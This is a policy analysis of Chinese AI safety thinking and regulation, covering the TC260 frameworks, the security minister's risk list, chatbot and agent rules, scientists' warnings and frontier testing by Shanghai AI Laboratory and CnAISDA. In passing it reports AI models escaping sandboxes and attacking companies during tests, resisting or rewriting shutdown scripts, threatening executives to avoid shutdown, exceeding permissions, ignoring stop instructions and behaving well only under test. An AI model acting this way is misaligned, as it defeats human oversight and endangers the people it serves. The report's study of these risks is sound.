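Officials use the phrase "loss of control" at home as well as abroad. It appeared in a 2024 framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, and Xi used it with the Politburo before he used it at an international conference. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson told the press that countries must keep AI from "getting out of control" and that China took "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. TC260 had published the same terms the day before, and Xi had used them in July.

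TC260 publishes the frameworks with an official English translation, and China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, quoted an expert who said version 2.0 brought China further into line with "international norms". The frameworks could therefore be meant chiefly for foreign audiences, but Sheehan and Singer mostly rejected this possibility. The CAC launched version 2.0 at its annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. China took a different initiative to the UN, about spreading AI through the economy. The first framework's main effect had also been on Chinese standards.

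Chinese leaders' statements on AI vary more in emphasis than in wording. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science policy, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked global competition over AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and that China would not compete recklessly. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, also reports that he compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can drive fast with confidence. Three months later Xi told the Politburo to concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software. The two men did not contradict each other, but Ding stressed restraint to a foreign audience, while Xi stressed catching up to a domestic one.

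Domestic coverage of version 3.0 was also rather dry. A state television report, carried on China National Radio's website (央广网) as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), focused on risk grades and on companies' duties at each stage of a product's life. It did not describe models that resist shutdown. In the report, a CAC official complained that China still lacked routine professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. This admission of China's own shortcomings is hard to explain as diplomacy, because it was made to a Chinese audience.

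Chinese viewers hear about runaway AI mostly through American examples. Six days after the framework came out, the Hong Kong news agency 中評社 relayed a state television report in *AI接連“越界” 失控風險引發科技業警覺*. The report said Google's Gemini had got onto the internet during a security test and broken into three companies, and that Anthropic and OpenAI models had done similar things. Such reports make the danger real to a Chinese audience and make American companies look careless. But officials have drawn a technical lesson from the same events. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, said on 1 September that frontier models that get around sandboxes and attack real systems called for particular vigilance, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

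### The security minister's list

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC runs. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises six kinds of risk, in this order:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use AI-generated text, images and video, along with automated accounts, to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale.
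2. **Cyberattacks.** AI finds weaknesses in computer systems faster and lowers the skill and money an attacker needs.
3. **Espionage and data leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather secrets, and careless Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. **Technology restrictions.** Some countries invoke national security to limit access to advanced technology and equipment.
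5. **Gaps in governance.** AI is developing faster than laws, ethical standards and regulators can keep up with.
6. **War.** Algorithms increasingly determine how accurate and effective strikes are.

*Anquan* clearly means security here. Foreigners are the source of the danger in every category except the fifth, which is about slow legislation. Chen wrote that the abuse described in the first category poses a "direct threat" to China's political, institutional and ideological security. Kyle Chan gave an example in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), saying that a fake video of Xi making an announcement could cause chaos before anyone corrected it.

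Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that Chen sees the risks mainly as matters of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between states. In the Infobae report, Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, concludes that Beijing approaches AI safety talks as part of a rivalry, not as a shared humanitarian mission.

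Gao may be putting too much weight on one author. The Ministry of State Security exists to catch spies and protect the Party from subversion, so its minister was likely to write about those threats. An American intelligence chief's list would probably look similar, with the countries reversed. The essay is good evidence of how China's security service ranks the dangers of AI, but weaker evidence of how the leadership as a whole ranks them. Still, the CAC evidently saw no conflict between Chen's list and its standards committee's framework, which discusses models that deceive their testers, since its magazine ran the list one day before the committee published the framework.

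Chen did not present AI mainly as a threat, either. In the opening of the essay, which Cowhig (2026) translated in the blog post *2026*, Chen follows Xi in calling innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". He puts development first and treats security as a minimum requirement, as the framework does.

Writing in 2025, Chen used the slogan "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", which AI Safety in China took as a sign of concern about loss of control. The slogan is weak evidence of that, because Wagner and Zhou trace it to the Politburo's 2018 session on AI, years before any model could have resisted a shutdown command.

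### Jobs, unrest and different worries

Chen's order of priorities fits Chan's argument that China has "a different set of worries" from America's. Chan writes that officials worry about threats to the Party and about chatbots that make people psychologically dependent or endanger children. He notes that Chinese leaders and company founders do not warn, as Sam Altman of OpenAI did in 2015, that superhuman AI might end humanity.

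Chinese officials also describe AI as a danger to employment. Version 1.0 only hinted at this, with a vague line about AI changing traditional views of employment, fertility and education and so challenging the social order. Version 2.0 states directly that AI makes labour less valuable as a factor of production and that demand for traditional labour will fall significantly. Sheehan and Singer call this a marked upgrade. The earlier wording links changes in work to social order, so officials might care about unemployment for more than economic reasons. This fear doesn't depend on a foreign enemy or on AI escaping human control, and it gives Beijing no obvious advantage over Washington. It is also awkward for the government, whose AI+ plan aims to put the technology into every part of the economy.

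Recent events prompted the two newer worries Chan sees, cyberattacks and runaway AI. Official concern about hacking rose after Anthropic announced in April 2026 a model with much stronger hacking abilities. An American security company then built an experimental tool that could quickly take over accounts on WeChat, the messaging service most people in China use. On runaway AI, Chan cites Xi's July speech and a warning about "extreme loss of control" from a senior CAC official, who referred to the American incidents.

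Version 3.0 is some evidence against Chan's view that Chinese policymakers think rapidly self-improving AI is a long way off. Four days before his article appeared, the document said that AI was already showing this tendency. Policymakers may well disagree among themselves. In late 2025, AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control over AI with general human-level abilities but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. The preface to version 3.0 suggests that views have shifted since then, at least among the experts who advise the CAC.

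The absence of public alarm in China is also limited evidence of a lack of concern. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet to "control, not consent". American executives can publish essays predicting the end of the world, but a Chinese founder who did so would be contradicting official optimism about a strategic industry. Chinese founders' silence therefore reveals little about what they privately think.

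### Whose control?

Sceptics' more basic objection is that "control" in Chinese official writing means control by the Party. Arcesati notes that "controllable" (可控) can refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for Chinese technology. The summary of the April 2025 session uses the word in at least two senses. Xi wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and he wanted the chips and software underneath it to be "independent and controllable", which means free of foreign dependence. An English reader who sees only "controllable" could mistake a remark about buying Chinese chips for one about rogue AI.

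China Media Project makes the fullest case that political control comes first. Its researcher Alex Colville examined an official safety standard from 2025 that calls for AI developers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Violations of "core socialist values" top the standard's list of 31 risks. In sample questions that one of the standard's drafting bodies helped write, a safe model has to recognise that advocating human rights can threaten state power. When Colville's team asked approved chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models recommended none and praised the government's efforts. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety also contributed to the standard, so Colville doubts that "safety" means to them what foreigners hope it does.

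He is right about that standard, and it counts against any claim that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are simply converging. But he wrote before versions 2.0 and 3.0, and much of their content, such as the circuit breakers and the account of models that rewrote their shutdown scripts, is hard to explain as censorship. The same is true of TC260's long report on AI agents. Its measures include limits on how far an agent may act alone and mechanisms for people to intervene, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These passages also use a different Chinese term, *shikong* (失控), which describes a system that has slipped out of control and is narrower than the general adjective "controllable".

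Political and technical control overlap in places. A model that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards would pass a censor's 2,000 questions as easily as a safety engineer's tests. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". If so, the Party's desire to stay in charge is itself a reason to take runaway AI seriously. A company's engineers, a regulator or the Party could all use a shutdown mechanism equally well, so the technical passages are evidence that Chinese officials want people to control AI, without showing which people they have in mind.

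## What binding rules require and what they cost Chinese companies

China has several binding AI rules that slow its own companies down or cost them money. These rules have delayed chatbots for months and stopped companies from offering virtual partners to children. None yet requires companies to check whether their models could help someone make a pathogen or would resist being switched off.

| Rule or policy | Status in December 2026 | Main danger | What it can cost a company |
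|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Forbidden political and social content | Delay or refusal before release |
| Labelling rules | In force | Fakes that people take for real | Engineering work |
| Measures on humanlike chatbots | In force since July 2026 | Emotional dependence, self-harm, harm to minors | Lost business, suspension, small fines |
| Policy on AI agents | Issued in May 2026 | Leaks and unauthorised actions | Filing, tests and recalls in sensitive sectors |
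| Mandatory standard for agent safety | In drafting | Leaks and unauthorised actions | Possible exclusion from the market |

### The 2023 measures

The CAC and six other national regulators issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. The measures cover services for the public in China but exempt research and in-house tools. The central requirement, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, is that anyone whose model could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register it with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. The company must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, deals fairly with customers, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

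The clearest burden on Chinese companies was delay. They held back chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the rules, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, and released a number of major products once the rules took effect that August. China's leaders were worried about the American lead at the time, so the delay was a real sacrifice. The sacrifice was limited because the measures also apply to foreign providers and let the government act against those that break them, and Chinese companies did not lose their home market to ChatGPT.

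Filing has since become routine. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year, which suggests that a competent company can expect to have its service registered. The measures leave fines to other laws, but regulators can also remove products. Tse cites 3,500 non-compliant AI products that they removed, though the total doesn't separate dangerous products from those whose makers had only skipped the paperwork.

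### One chatbot, from filing to release

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a model and wants to offer it as a chatbot app. The 2023 measures don't apply while only the company's own engineers use the model. To launch the app, the company uses GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard from April 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it turns the measures' general duties into criteria that a tester can check.

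1. **Documents.** The company assembles records showing that its training data is compliant and that the people who labelled the data followed the rules. It also needs a plan for monitoring the model after release.
2. **Tests.** It tests the model against 31 risks, which cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The bank of at least 2,000 questions that China Media Project examined belongs to this stage, and the standard sets numerical pass marks.
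3. **Filing.** The company registers the model with the regulator. "Filing" sounds like a notification, but the review comes before the launch, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* calls the system a licensing regime.
4. **Release.** The app goes public with labels on its output and a channel for complaints. If the model produces illegal content, the company has to stop it, retrain the model if necessary and report the problem.
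5. **Additions.** If the company later gives the chatbot a companion personality, it must do a further safety assessment and send the report to the provincial CAC office. App stores have to check that it has done so. Another assessment is due when the companion service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 active users a month.

A model that could write working malware, or that behaved well only when it detected a test, might pass all of these steps if it gave acceptable answers to the questions.

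### Labels and companions

Chinese rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar material, have required labels since January 2023. Separate labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The rules are meant to prevent deception, from ordinary fraud to the fake video of Xi that Chan worries about. Labels cost companies little, so the rules show little about how much officials would give up to reduce AI risk.

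The rule on humanlike chatbots is more expensive. The CAC and four other bodies issued it on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, as Duball reported in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. It applies to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other humanlike services. The service must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to a machine, and must not try to keep anyone from leaving a conversation. If a user seems suicidal, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

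This rule forbids companies to flatter users excessively or induce emotional dependence, even though companion apps make money when people become attached to them. Its list of banned content still begins with national security and subversion. But a censor has no particular reason to care whether a lonely teenager becomes dependent on a chatbot, so the rule is good evidence that officials take psychological harm seriously.

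Officials seem to have limited the cost to the wider industry by narrowing the rules' scope. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) described the draft as covering personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots as well as companions. The final text excludes customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, which are the uses the government's AI+ plan is meant to spread.

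The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm, the maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows penalties of up to $1 million, and New York's allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. But the American laws rely on disclosure and incident reports, while Chinese regulators can suspend a service or order it to stop, and app stores can refuse to list it. Losing the service would worry a company far more than the fine.

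### OpenClaw and the policy on agents

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Central regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

Officials gave fairly concrete reasons. China's national cybersecurity emergency centre warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. The industry ministry, through its vulnerability database, said the agent runs continuously, makes its own decisions and can call on outside systems, so misleading instructions, a faulty setting or a hostile takeover could lead it to do things nobody had authorised. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that another national database recorded 111 OpenClaw vulnerabilities in two weeks of April. The national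 virus centre also found many counterfeit add-ons carrying Trojans.

TC260 then issued a draft security guide for OpenClaw AI agents, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*. On 1 July, it issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*.

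Here officials did slow down a popular product, while the AI+ plan's target was for adoption of agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027. But the curbs applied only to the state's own offices and companies, and private firms kept using the product. An executive at Tuya Smart, a cloud platform company, told Xinhua that its entire workforce had "digital employees" based on modified versions of OpenClaw. OpenClaw was also free, so restricting it cost less than banning a Chinese company's best-selling product would have.

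Officials worried mainly about data security, meaning leaked secrets and intrusions by attackers. An agent that deletes someone's email by mistake is also a small example of loss of control, as Zhang and colleagues point out, though far from the catastrophic kind.

On 8 May the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued their policy on AI agents in general. The policy, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divides decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say over what an agent does by itself. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to apply filing, testing and product recall measures. For entertainment and office work, the policy relies mostly on companies to assess themselves.

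The policy lists "loss of operational control" among security risks, alongside data poisoning and privacy leaks. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) gives it more prominence, citing privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour as reasons for acting. The Q&A also describes the policy as a way of carrying out the AI+ plan. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) counts 19 uses that the policy promotes.

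The policy sets out what officials and industry should build, and most of the enforceable duties would have to come later. Reuters wrote that the rules "require" developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. In the Geopolitechs translation, however, that passage is a goal for developing tools, and many of the other security measures begin with "research" or "explore".

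Geopolitechs also explains why catastrophe isn't central to it. Many Chinese experts think that stories of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, even though people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access or switch it off. That answer is reasonable for an office assistant but weaker for models like those in TC260's 2026 framework, which resisted shutdown.

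### What is in preparation

In July 2026 China's standards administration approved a project to write a mandatory national standard on AI agent safety. It would be the first in the world, according to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026). The CAC is in charge, and the lead drafters are the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile, a state electronics standards institute and the national cybersecurity emergency centre. The standard will cover agents offered to the public. Its drafters want requirements that testers can check and regulators can use to decide which products may enter the market.

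宜 lists the dangers as leaks, misuse of tools, agents whose permissions get out of control and agents that drift from what the user intended. A binding test for the last two would do more to address loss of control than any Chinese rule now in force. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) says the standard would take regulation beyond content moderation and training data. The project also has a competitive motive, since the Chinese article presents it as a way to win influence over international rules for agents.

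In June the market regulator released seven national standards on how AI agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools. It plans to make the standards on identity codes compulsory when the time is right, according to etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026). The codes would make it easier to trace a misbehaving agent to whoever runs it, but they wouldn't show whether the agent was safe to release.

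China has yet to pass a general AI law, though the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both mentioned one. In March 2026 the national legislature's Standing Committee promised only further research, as Cao and Jiang (2026) reported in *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*. That May, the State Council promised in its 2026 plan to "accelerate" comprehensive AI legislation, but National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists the 14 bills the Council planned to submit, and none is an AI law.

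In the most recent promise, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said on 3 November that the agency was speeding up legislation, with safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Companies would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but would also get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which they can try things out under looser rules. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* describes the plan as one of the fullest attempts to prevent loss of control, although the remarks it reports include no specific test for that danger. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted on 4 November that China still had no national AI law. A month later, in *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026), the law firm Chang Tsi & Partners saw no consensus that the country needs one.

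Courts are meanwhile applying older laws to AI. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court said that an AI company is normally liable only if it was at fault, and that product liability covers robots and self-driving cars but not AI services without a physical form. According to Chang Tsi & Partners, one provider was not held liable because it had clearly warned users about its model's limitations. Chinese developers therefore face strict checks on their chatbots' output, but fairly ordinary legal risk if a chatbot causes harm.

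### No required test for dangerous capabilities

Zhang and colleagues reviewed China's rules in 2026 and found that catastrophic risk had entered official policy through non-binding documents, while binding regulation still dealt mainly with content and security. No rule required companies to test their models for the ability to help with weapons, for serious hacking ability or for signs that they could escape control. The May policy and the projects begun since then have not changed this. A draft export-control list from October 2026 would restrict the transfer abroad of very large or high-performing models, but it would not require safety tests before their release in China.

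The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI risk monitoring and assessment only in general terms. New ethics rules from March 2026 go a little further by requiring organisations whose AI work raises ethical risks to set up ethics committees. They also require outside expert review of some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. Xinhua says reviewers look for "controllability", among other qualities, but a committee can discuss whether a model is controllable without testing it experimentally.

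An early version of China's chatbot standard, from February 2024, told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. None of the 31 risks in the 2025 standard is of this kind.

The emergency system has a similar gap. The national emergency plan covers AI incidents, and the law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 TC260 applied those phases to generative AI in a guide that sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guide recommends real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, but it is only advisory. A company that has never tested whether its model can design a pathogen would also struggle to notice an emergency coming.

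### Whether the burden is evidence of concern

The rules suggest that Beijing will hold back Chinese companies for the sake of some kinds of *anquan* (safety or security). Officials delayed the country's chatbots over content, restricted a profitable kind of companion app over psychological harm and kept a popular agent out of government offices over data security. But the rules are little evidence of concern about runaway AI, because a government that had never thought about it, and cared only about social order, children and state secrets, could have issued almost exactly the same ones.

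Zhang and colleagues think regulators could add frontier safety requirements to the existing process, in which companies submit documents and test results before release. Regulators could require developers to submit a frontier safety policy that names dangerous levels of capability and commits them to specific precautions if a model reaches those levels. They could also add tests for catastrophic risks to the existing 31, perhaps using a set that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. These changes would not strictly require a new agency or law.

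The CAC's rule on humanlike chatbots applied the familiar pattern of assessment and filing to a harm that has little to do with censorship, and it went from draft to final in under four months. The CAC could presumably move as fast on biological weapons if the leadership wanted it to. That makes it somewhat harder to blame slow bureaucracy for the missing tests for dangers such as pathogens and deception, although good tests for these are more difficult to design than a reminder after two hours of use.

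Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even if tests were added, companies might underreport their results and evaluations could miss dangers nobody has foreseen.

The filing requirement can also come too late. It applies when a company offers a model to the public, and the 2023 measures exempt research and internal use. Yet several of the escapes that alarmed Chinese officials in 2026 happened during testing. A Chinese model could escape from its developer's laboratory before the company had any duty to file it.

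## What Chinese scientists, advisers and companies believe and do

No binding rule requires Chinese companies to test whether a model would resist shutdown or help someone build a weapon, so this testing is voluntary. Some of China's most senior AI scientists have warned about these dangers for years, mostly to Chinese audiences. The companies that build the models have done much less, although they did more in 2026 than before.

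### The scientists who warn of catastrophe

Some Chinese scientists were warning about AI's risks before the American controls on advanced chips began in October 2022, so those early warnings cannot have been attempts to get the controls lifted. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote that there was no fundamental obstacle to building a "superbrain" that surpassed the human one. He was hopeful, but said it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. In 2021 Huang wrote a paper with Gao Wen, who runs a major AI laboratory, and five others on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. They argued that such a system might improve itself until it far surpassed people, and that without enough countermeasures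 the result would "inevitably be catastrophic", as Sheehan recounts in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024).

The 2021 paper was also rather muddled. It recommends evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by trial and selection, as a feasible way to give AI human values, but a paragraph later it says this would be extremely difficult. Logogram suspects that ideas like these had never faced much hostile debate.

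Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, is the most influential scientist in this group. He spent thirty years at American universities, returned to China in 2004 as a dean at Tsinghua University, and has raised AI safety in talks since about 2020. In October 2023, he and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council, warned of human extinction in a paper they wrote with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

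Yao's examples have become more specific as models have improved. In June 2025 he spoke of "existential risks" and described a model that had sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down, according to *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025). This happened in a test with a fictional company. In July 2026 he named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the main dangers, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026), a report by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

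Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is blunter. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. In an interview that MIRI cites, he said a superintelligent system would see humans as humans see ants. He and Huang both signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, contributes more to this group's diplomacy than to its theory.

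They disagree about how near the danger is and what to do about it. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024, Gao called AGI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted to shift research urgently towards safety. Zhou proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve equally fast, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. It isn't obvious how anyone would measure both on the same scale. Huang has moved away from the idea of a pause. Asked in 2025 whether pushing capabilities conflicted with safety, he said that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp, and that the right response was to build stronger shields.

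Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, thinks people have already begun to lose control of AI. In 2022 he said people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines became about as intelligent as humans, but had lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to steer. Zhang is also chief scientist at RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

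These scientists can't openly contradict the Party, and prominent people sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But Logogram points out that the scientists have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. Most of the statements it collects appeared in Chinese, often in speeches to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad, so they were probably not meant to fool foreigners. Some speakers may still have wanted to look farsighted.

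### Advisers with other priorities

Other advisers see AI mainly as a way to revive a slowing economy. They call it a new "engine" of growth that will lift every industry, and Ji Mo, the chief China economist at the Singaporean bank DBS, has said it could partly offset the cost of an ageing population. Scholars and advisers who want to develop AI faster also like to quote an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which lets them present faster development as a form of *anquan* (here, national security).

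A third body of opinion doubts that AI will deliver the growth. Fu collected its arguments in November 2025:

- **Hype.** Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people take isolated successes out of context and promise too much. Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, saw a significant gap before large models could serve as real production tools.
- **Waste.** Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, warned that local governments' blind support for new industries would create overcapacity, as it had in solar panels and electric vehicles.
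- **Productivity.** Wu Xiaoying of Peking University said that heavy spending on AI had not shown up in economy-wide productivity.
- **Jobs.** Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that the benefits of technological progress do not trickle down to employment.

Models have improved a lot since these people spoke, so the doubts about usefulness may no longer hold. The worry about jobs gets stronger as AI gets better.

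People who doubt that AI is very capable can support the same policy as people who fear it will be catastrophic, for opposite reasons. An official who thinks large models are overhyped might cut a province's AI budget, and a foreign observer might mistake this for caution about safety. The official would have little reason to fear runaway AI, since a technology that can't yet do useful factory work is unlikely to escape human control.

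Many people inside the companies don't think in terms of runaway AI. Chinese labs generally define AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several, Alvin Wang Graylin reports in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of accounts from that July's World AI Conference. On that definition, reaching AGI would be a commercial success, though it would cause problems for employment.

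The Chinese public seems optimistic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese figure probably overstates the enthusiasm, because Ipsos's sample there is more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and censorship limits the criticism people hear. Even so, Chinese leaders face little popular pressure to slow AI down, so when they talk about loss of control, they are probably not responding to public alarm.

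### From scientists to CnAISDA

Sheehan writes that the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 turned AI risk from a specialist worry into a policy subject. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research organisation, held a full day of talks on frontier AI safety between leading Chinese and Western scientists. That November China sent a vice minister of science to Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and signed its declaration on frontier risks. Sheehan did not take the signature as proof that China's top leaders were concerned, because the declaration required nothing new and Chinese officials feared being left out of international rule-making.

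Chinese fears of exclusion were partly justified, because Britain, the United States and others set up AI safety institutes and linked them in a network that at first left China out. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents CnAISDA, the safety network launched alongside a summit in Paris in February 2025, as China's bid to be included.

The founders of CnAISDA include:

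- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which do research;
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- two bodies under the industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank, and CCID, a centre for industrial development.

Unlike the other members, CCID has little connection to AI. It coordinates industry groups such as the semiconductor association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) suggest that it may be there to argue for development and balance the members who worry about safety.

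In late 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers. It used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. An official of the NDRC, the economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed the government's backing, but nobody outside seemed to know what it involved. When the Party leadership called in 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, many observers had expected a stronger body, a domestic institute that would test frontier models. Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, even though the experts who run it appear genuinely worried.

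By 2026 CnAISDA was more active, but its role was much the same. On 18 July it ran a closed workshop in Shanghai on testing frontier models and protecting critical infrastructure. The more than 70 participants included conference delegates from Britain and the United States and science officials from foreign embassies. CnAISDA's members supplied the research, with Yao presenting Tsinghua's work on automated safety testing and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presenting a model for grading how mature a developer's safety practices are. The organisers' report describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign institutes and mentions no power over Chinese companies.

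American policy has made that outward-facing role harder. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on the Entity List, which bars organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The rules still allow non-commercial contact, but it isn't entirely clear when a technical conversation becomes a technology transfer, so cautious Americans are likely to stay away. The listing probably harmed dialogue more than safety research. BAAI had hosted the 2023 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, but according to Logogram it has not produced much safety research of its own, despite the warnings of its chairman, Huang.

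### Who tests the models

Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most substantial testing. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI, Brian Tse's organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks. Assessors consider where a model will be deployed, who might cause harm and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. They compare the results with two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger precautions, and a red line marks an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable.

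The laboratory then applied the method to Chinese and foreign models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The 2025 edition covered seven kinds of danger, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and AI that carries out AI research without control. No model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, reached the yellow zone. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) revisited five of the risk areas in a February update.

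Most of these dangers would not concern a censor, so the tests are better evidence of worry about catastrophe than anything in China's binding rules. The laboratory also used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the work as converging with American and British testing in both the risks examined and the methods used. But Shanghai AI Laboratory also trains its own models, so it may be judging its competitors.

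Other Chinese testers have found more to worry about. In some trials of *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests created by Zeng's institute, models exceeded their permissions or ignored a human instruction to stop. CAICT examined DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM models in 2025 and rated two models as high risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT published most of the results without naming the models, which spares the companies embarrassment but means customers can't tell which products to avoid.

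Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that frontier models were getting better at refusing misuse, but that their safety against loss of control had stopped improving. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

### What the companies have done

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance under CAICT. The text closely followed the promises on safety assessments, capability thresholds and release decisions that leading AI companies around the world had made at a summit in Seoul that May. In July 2025, CnAISDA presented a slightly stronger version, with a little more on frontier risks. DeepSeek, then China's most famous AI company, and some other important developers did not sign it.

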